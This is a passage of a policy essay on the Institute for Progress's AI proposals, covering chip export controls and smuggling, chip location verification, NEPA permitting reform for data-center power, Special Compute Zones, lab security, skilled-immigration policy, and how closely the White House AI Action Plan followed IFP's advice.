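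The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that between 10 and 80 percent is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The documented cases are uncertain too. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for about 90 percent of the compute in Epoch's list of diversions, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

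Epoch's middle estimate for 2025 alone is about 3.5 percent of IFP's figure for American production that year, close to IFP's 4 percent. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were fully independent, because Epoch based part of its model on Grunewald and Fist's, and Fist commented on the report.

Feith reads the smuggling as a sign that the controls are working. It does show that Chinese buyers can't get what they want legally, and Epoch notes that smuggled servers may sell for one and a half to two times the original price. But people would also smuggle chips if the controls were failing. The distribution of chips is better evidence for the controls. Epoch estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including what China makes itself, though some of that gap reflects money rather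 than export rules.

### Tracking chips after export

If a large share of China's compute is smuggled, better enforcement could widen the American lead without new bans. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of IFP describes BIS as chronically short of money and staff. Feith told senators that the government was on course in 2026 to make its fewest additions in a decade to the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that need a license to buy controlled goods. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who tell BIS about illegal exports (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

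Burga's own proposal would have the chips do some of the checking. A trusted server sends a short message to a chip, the chip answers using a key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. Data travels through optical fiber at about 125 miles per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer in four milliseconds, the chip can't be much more than 250 miles away. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look closer by speeding up the signal.

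The method has two weaknesses. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, though BIS would then know which chips had stopped responding and could send someone to check. A more determined smuggler could extract the chip's key and use it to make another machine respond from the permitted location. Burga thinks this would be very hard to do for thousands of chips, and perhaps possible only for a hostile government with physical access to them. That is a serious exception when the concern is China, so Burga opposes using such features to justify sales there. Fist also told Congress that existing security features are vulnerable to physical attack.

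The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect diversion. Adamson and colleagues cite it as an example of the strong enforcement that could stop smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

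Burga warns that a blanket requirement for compulsory features could force companies to install technology that isn't ready, but he considers it reasonable to require location checks because advanced chips can already perform them.

The bill may not lead to location checks at all. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits," and gives it up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that smugglers could move chips before a scheduled visit. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection doesn't depend on legal expertise. A predictable audit would be much less effective than a check that BIS could run every month.

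The committee voted 42–0 for the Chip Security Act, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga. The act is due to join the AI Overwatch Act in the new defense bill. Faisal reported on December 4, 2026, that congressional leaders expected to release the bill's text within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law, but its effect will depend on the final wording.

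### Chipmaking equipment

The third chip bill in the package, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking equipment. IFP's staff want tighter rules on that equipment too. Adamson and colleagues think the best way to protect America's lead is to limit chip sales in the short term and equipment and memory in the long term.

Adamson and colleagues concentrate on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. China can't buy the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, so its factories use deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which can produce fine patterns if they print the same layer several times. The United States and its allies restrict most of these too, but in late 2025 most Chinese buyers could still order older models capable of making processors for AI chips and advanced memory. Adamson and colleagues would ban them all. They would also make sellers of high-bandwidth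 memory check their customers more thoroughly.

They expect a ban to last because Chinese companies have no share of the market for immersion machines, and one analyst thinks they won't gain a meaningful share for ten years. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field, sold its first immersion machine in 2003, but the technology didn't reach the standard that Huawei's processors need until 2018. Chinese engineers, who were already testing a prototype in 2025, might move faster because they know what the finished machine should do and can study the immersion machines they own.

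A ban on new machines also wouldn't remove the ones China already has. If SemiAnalysis is right that China has spare capacity to make processors, the ban would affect Huawei mostly by limiting its supply of memory, because Chinese companies still have to build up memory production.

The bigger obstacle is that America doesn't control enough of the equipment supply. Feith told senators that China buys enormous quantities of equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies undercut American ones, and that American firms use loopholes to sell from their overseas sites. If Washington acts alone, American toolmakers lose sales and China may still get its machines. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt the same limits. If they refused, the government could use its authority over foreign products that rely on American technology. This would address part of Castro's concern that new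 restrictions would hurt American companies and help their competitors, but only if the allies cooperate or the threat works.

### Chinese companies overseas

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to stop chips from reaching China through other countries by restricting sales to nearly all of those countries. Burga understood the rule's purpose but thought broad bans weakened American companies and encouraged buyers to look for other suppliers. He also identified a loophole that let a company in a partly restricted country import chips equivalent to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a license, and put no limit on how many companies there could do this. Burga wanted to cut the allowance to the equivalent of 200 H100s in places where smuggling was likely, unless the chips had approved security features.

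The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and negotiated chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia directly.

Dropping the Diffusion Rule seems to have unintentionally loosened the controls on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Since 2022 the controls had covered Chinese companies wherever they operated, but the Biden administration had moved that restriction into the rule. Once the government stopped enforcing the rule, Feith explained, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy Blackwell servers that its parent couldn't. On May 31, 2026, BIS stated that such sales need a license.

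Feith suspects that another gap lets Chinese companies order advanced chips from manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. Through 2024, Huawei illicitly obtained 2.9 million processors from TSMC. Adamson and colleagues calculate that this is enough for 290,000 B300-equivalents, more than Huawei will make in all of 2026.

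## What does he want America to build at home?

Keeping chips out of China does little for the United States if American companies can't get enough electricity to run their own. Stapp's answer is to apply the "abundance agenda" to AI. Its supporters think many of America's shortages are caused by rules that block supply, and that the government should change those rules. Much of Stapp's writing on infrastructure is about one of these laws, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

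### How environmental review slows a project

NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve or fund it. It applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Most qualify for a categorical exclusion, which means the agency has already decided that actions of that type do little harm. A big power line may need an environmental impact statement, the longest kind of review. NEPA doesn't require an agency to choose the cleaner option, so opponents who sue have to argue that the agency didn't study the effects carefully enough.

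The Institute for Progress (IFP) essay *A Grand Bargain for Permitting Reform* (2023), which carries Stapp's name, puts the average environmental impact statement at 1,703 pages, up from a few dozen in NEPA's early days. The essay attributes this growth to the courts. A judge can halt a project over a mistake in the paperwork, so officials write very long documents to guard against lawsuits that may never come. If they lose in court, they redo the study, and opponents can sue over the new version. Schifman (2026) describes the same cycle in IFP's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*.

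Stapp's essay proposes limiting how long courts can hold up construction. In one version, a three-year clock starts when an agency announces its review. The agency already has two years to finish an impact statement, which leaves about a year for lawsuits. Once the three years are up, no court could stop the project under NEPA. The essay gives less support to simply shortening the deadline for filing suit, because that deadline usually restarts when an agency redoes its work, and local residents are more likely to miss it than professional campaigners.

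In exchange, Democrats would get transmission lines. Congress would require each region to be able to trade a minimum amount of electricity with its neighbors, perhaps 30 percent, but states and utilities would decide where to build. Republicans had objected to federal regulators choosing the routes and making conservative states pay for other states' renewable power.

The Institute for Progress also lists a 2024 essay by Stapp called *Moving Past Environmental Proceduralism*. The title echoes a common complaint about NEPA, set out by the Foundation for American Innovation, that the law only prescribes steps for officials to follow, whereas the Clean Air Act sets limits on pollution. Pollution has fallen 77 percent under the Clean Air Act, while the economy has nearly tripled.

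Defenders of environmental review reject the diagnosis. In *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025) deny that federal reviews cause most delays or that opponents routinely use environmental law as a weapon. The low number of lawsuits supports them. Opponents file a little over 100 NEPA suits a year, roughly one for every thousand federal actions, and the National Association of Environmental Professionals counted only 32 appeals court decisions in 2025.

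But most of those thousand actions are routine, unlike building a power plant for an AI data center. CSIS's *Qualified Infrastructure Authorization* found that 61 percent of impact statements still take more than two years. Showing that fear of lawsuits is the reason is harder, because nobody can count the pages officials added out of that fear.

In *The Price of Speed*, Xuereb (2026) objects that weaker review shifts the burdens of development without reducing them. If an agency skips a study, people living next to the plant may suffer harm the study would have identified. This is a better argument against exemptions than against Stapp's bargain, which keeps the study and shortens the dispute afterwards. In *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, Liscow (2025) offers those neighbors more than Stapp's bargain does by pairing fewer lawsuits at the end of the process with more public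 participation at the start.

The Supreme Court has since done some of what reformers wanted. In *Seven County* (2025), it held that agencies should study the project in front of them, not other projects that it might lead to. Congress has been slower. The Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024 was close to Stapp's trade but never became law. Mortimer (2025), in *Bureaucracy Blocks Green Progress*, describes it as the result of years of debate. In November 2025, a House committee advanced another bill, the SPEED Act, with a 150-day limit for filing lawsuits. SEEC's *Trump Is the Biggest Wild Card in Permitting Reform* (2025) suggests that a deal would now have to limit Trump's power to interfere with wind and solar permits. In his 2023 essay, Stapp worried about judges and didn't plan for a president who blocks projects himself.

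### Power for data centers

IFP's series *Compute in America* (2024) applied these ideas to AI. Its last part, from early 2025, reported that companies were planning clusters of linked chips. Each cluster would draw as much as 5 gigawatts, about 50 times as much as the biggest AI clusters of the time and as much as several nuclear plants produce. IFP expected AI data centers worldwide to need another 130 gigawatts within about five years, more than Japan generates on average. Companies have kept spending on that scale. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts 2026 spending by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion.

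Electricity is a small part of that bill. IFP calculated that a data center using Nvidia's H100 cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life, while power cost $552 a year. Leaving the equipment idle for a month therefore wastes more than a year's electricity costs. Companies will pay well over the usual price for power that is available soon, day and night.

Every source of such power has a problem. A gas plant takes as little as three years to build, but turbine makers have long waiting lists. The plant may also need 20 years to pay for itself, while the chips it powers last four. The last American nuclear plant to open was seven years late and $17 billion over budget. Geothermal companies could in theory supply 5 gigawatts from 1,500 wells, which IFP thinks the oil and gas workforce could drill in five years. However, no one had yet shown that the newer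 techniques work at that scale. A new transmission line takes ten years on average.

IFP's staff differ over which of these problems matters most. In *Compute in America*, a talk about the same proposals, Datta called permitting delays caused by the risk of lawsuits the key barrier. The written report stresses the shortage of round-the-clock power and of turbines. The difference matters because a fast permit doesn't help a company that can't get a turbine. IFP's claim that the largest turbine maker had sold out beyond 2030 was weakly supported, since it relied partly on a post on X and interviews with two industry experts.

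### Special Compute Zones

IFP proposed concentrating on a few zones. The president would appoint an official to run the program, and agencies would list suitable federal land, nuclear sites and retiring coal plants, which already have grid connections. Inside each zone, the government would then speed up permits, equipment orders and loans for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts.

Most of the legal power would come from the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defense. One part of the act could force suppliers to fill data centers' orders for turbines and transformers first. Unless manufacturers expand, other buyers, perhaps local utilities, would wait longer. Another part allows loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law." IFP thinks this could justify waiving NEPA for the most urgent projects and perhaps overriding local zoning, though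 it admits that projects under the act have always gone through NEPA review.

*Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist's short version for rebuilding.tech, would also use NEPA's emergency procedure and a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act. Fist would also use secrecy rules to shield projects from legal challenges. These ideas go much further than the bargain in Stapp's 2023 essay, which set out to preserve good-faith lawsuits. They also require a court to accept that a commercial data center is a defense project. IFP created part of the difficulty by proposing to build on federal land, where local governments have little control but construction automatically triggers NEPA.

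New categorical exclusions look safer. A company that wants a federal loan for a small reactor may now have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before the full environmental review is finished and the Energy Department can release any money. IFP would exclude design work, site studies and early purchases of materials from that review, so the department could pay for them in stages.

### Protecting AI labs from spies

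IFP would require companies to protect their models in return for federal help getting power faster. Running a stolen model costs much less than training it, so the thief gets most of the benefit of the data center without building one. Yet a lab that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. IFP's condition would put all labs that want federal help under the same security rules.

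The conditions would start with existing standards, including the Pentagon's highest certification level for contractors. IFP doubts that these would stop the best state hackers, so it also wants intelligence agencies to advise the labs, test their defenses, screen staff with sensitive access and track equipment on its way to the data centers.

In its March 2025 response to the government's request for ideas on AI, IFP also proposed that the Defense Department build a secure data center as a pilot project. The center would meet "Security Level 4" on a scale developed by RAND, meaning it could withstand routine attacks from the most capable foreign hackers. IFP said no AI training center had reached that level. A pilot has an advantage over the zones because the government can build it directly. A zone's conditions affect only companies that want what the zone offers, and a company that finds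 its own power on private land can ignore them.

### Chip factories

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 put $52 billion into American chipmaking. A company can usually build a factory on private land without a NEPA review, but a federal grant can trigger one, so the subsidy could delay the construction it was meant to speed up. In his 2023 essay, Stapp suggested waivers for these factories as one of several small additions to a permitting deal. In October 2024, President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, which exempted many of these factories, including those where construction began by the end of that year.

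Stapp supported the idea a year before it became law. But his essay noted that both parties were already interested, and the chip companies had strong reasons to lobby for it. Crediting IFP with the law would require more evidence, such as a sponsor saying that the wording came from IFP.

### The case for skilled immigrants

Factories also need engineers. *The Case for High-Skilled Immigration Reform*, a 2022 essay that the Institute for Progress lists under Stapp's name, criticizes Congress for passing the chip subsidies without providing for the workers the factories would need. The House had voted to exempt immigrants with advanced science and engineering degrees from the limits on green cards (permanent residence), but the final law left this out. TSMC had already reported delays at its new Arizona factory because it couldn't find enough workers.

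The essay notes that immigrants are 14 percent of the population but account for 30 percent of American patents. It also cites an estimate by Stanford economists that skilled immigration explains nearly three quarters of American innovation since 1976. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the effect comes through immigrants' American-born colleagues. According to IFP's 2025 submission, most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States are foreign-born, and immigrants founded 66 percent of the top AI start-ups.

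Figures like these don't show what would have happened without the immigrants, since Americans might have started some of the companies. A study of former competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad is more persuasive. Those who moved to the United States became up to six times as productive as those who moved elsewhere, even after the researchers accounted for their talent as teenagers.

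Stapp's essay calls for Congress to lift the green card limits, but it also lists changes that need no vote. The government could make the O-1 visa for "extraordinary ability," which has no annual limit, easier for start-up founders and AI specialists to get. It could let more exchange visitors stay without first going home for two years. It could also replace the lottery for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, in which a world expert has about the same chance as a beginner in IT. Employers had filed nearly 500,000 petitions for 85,000 places that year. The Institute for Progress' *High-Skilled Immigration* summarizes a later IFP estimate that a better way of choosing could almost double the program's economic value without adding visas.

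Critics say employers use these visas to hire cheaply. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has called Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign students work in their field for one to three years, "a pipeline for cheap foreign labor," in a statement reprinted as *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program to Protect American Jobs* (2026). Stapp concedes part of this when he attacks the lottery, since a random draw doesn't favor the people America needs most. IFP's immigration staff want minimum wages to rise with experience, which should make it harder to pay a veteran engineer as little as a new graduate.

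Some of the people admitted might steal trade secrets, and IFP notes in its submission that foreign nationals have taken them from leading AI labs. IFP proposes vetting people who work on sensitive systems. That seems more sensible than keeping out a large part of the field's workforce, but only if the vetting is good.

### What has happened to the visas

In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, which officials later limited to workers outside the country. One federal court upheld the fee that December. Another ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax, and a third blocked it that September, days after Trump extended it for a year. DHS has suspended the fee while the cases continue, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics.

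The administration is also trying another route. In August, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit, including those for graduates already in the country. DHS expects this to raise $8.8 billion a year, assuming employers still fill all 85,000 places. A critic told Fortune (2026) that DHS can't both count on that money and argue that the fee will deter employers. IFP thinks places could go unused, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

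In October DHS proposed a fee for OPT too, of $70,000 for the first period and $30,000 for any later one. In *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Shen (2026) called the fee a "prohibitive tax" on students and employers who had done nothing wrong. It would also affect the route many AI founders take into the country. IFP found that 72 percent of the immigrants who founded top AI start-ups first came on student visas.

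A high fee does favor workers whom employers value highly, as Stapp wanted the H-1B to do. But it also favors employers with more money now, since a bank could pay it more easily than a start-up hiring a brilliant graduate. Stapp also predicted in his essay that executive reforms in this area would probably outlast a change of president, because skilled immigration was "perhaps the least polarized corner" of the subject, but that prediction now looks too hopeful.

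### IFP's advice and Trump's AI Action Plan

Immigration is also where IFP's March 2025 submission differs most from the AI Action Plan that the White House published that July.

| Subject | What IFP proposed | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Special Compute Zones, NEPA exclusions, federal land, security conditions for labs | NEPA exclusions and federal land, but no such zones; limits on adversaries' equipment |
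| Open models | Prizes for American developers, free hosting on a national research system | Support for open models and wider access to computing for researchers |
| Reliability and security research | Large programs to understand how models work, a pilot secure data center | A research program on the same problem, secure data centers for military and intelligence use |
| Testing models | A national security mission for the government's AI testing institute | National security testing by the same institute, under a new name |
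| Foreign talent | Easier visas and active recruitment | Training for American workers, nothing on recruiting abroad |
| Export controls | Location features on chips, limits on the H20, more money for BIS | Location features and stronger enforcement, no limit on the H20 |

The plan broadly matched IFP's advice on most subjects, but matched it in detail on fewer. This doesn't show that IFP influenced the plan, because many others also sent advice. The government published 10,068 responses to its request, according to NITRD, the federal office that collected them, and Just Security names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CNAS among the respondents. Others shared some of IFP's ideas. Biden had already opened federal land to data centers in January 2025, and Goetzel describes an OpenAI proposal for "AI Economic Zones." The location features are slightly better evidence of IFP's influence, because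 fewer groups had worked on them, but Fist's former colleagues at CNAS had promoted the idea too.

The clearest differences are where Trump had strong political reasons to disagree. IFP could help officials do what they already wanted, but there is no sign here that it changed their minds about foreign workers or the H20.

### AI for science

Stapp and Watney named their founding essay *Progress is a policy choice*, and IFP's proposals on AI and science follow from that idea. Companies were already spending vast sums on AI, but IFP argued in its submission that the government should spend money too, because companies choose research they can sell, leaving gaps in areas such as basic science and the reliability of AI models.

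IFP would fill some of the gaps with prizes for open models that help with diagnosing disease, discovering drugs, designing materials or analyzing genomes. Agencies have had the power to offer prizes since 2010, and pay only if somebody succeeds. The Vesuvius Challenge, one of IFP's examples, produced an open model that can read ancient scrolls too badly burned to unroll. IFP also wanted an effort as ambitious as the Human Genome Project to research how AI models work, with prizes and promises to buy whatever met a set standard.

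IFP made these proposals as an institution. Prizes suit problems with a clear endpoint, such as reading a scroll. But after a model suggests a promising drug, years of laboratory work and clinical trials remain, and a prize for the model doesn't pay for them.
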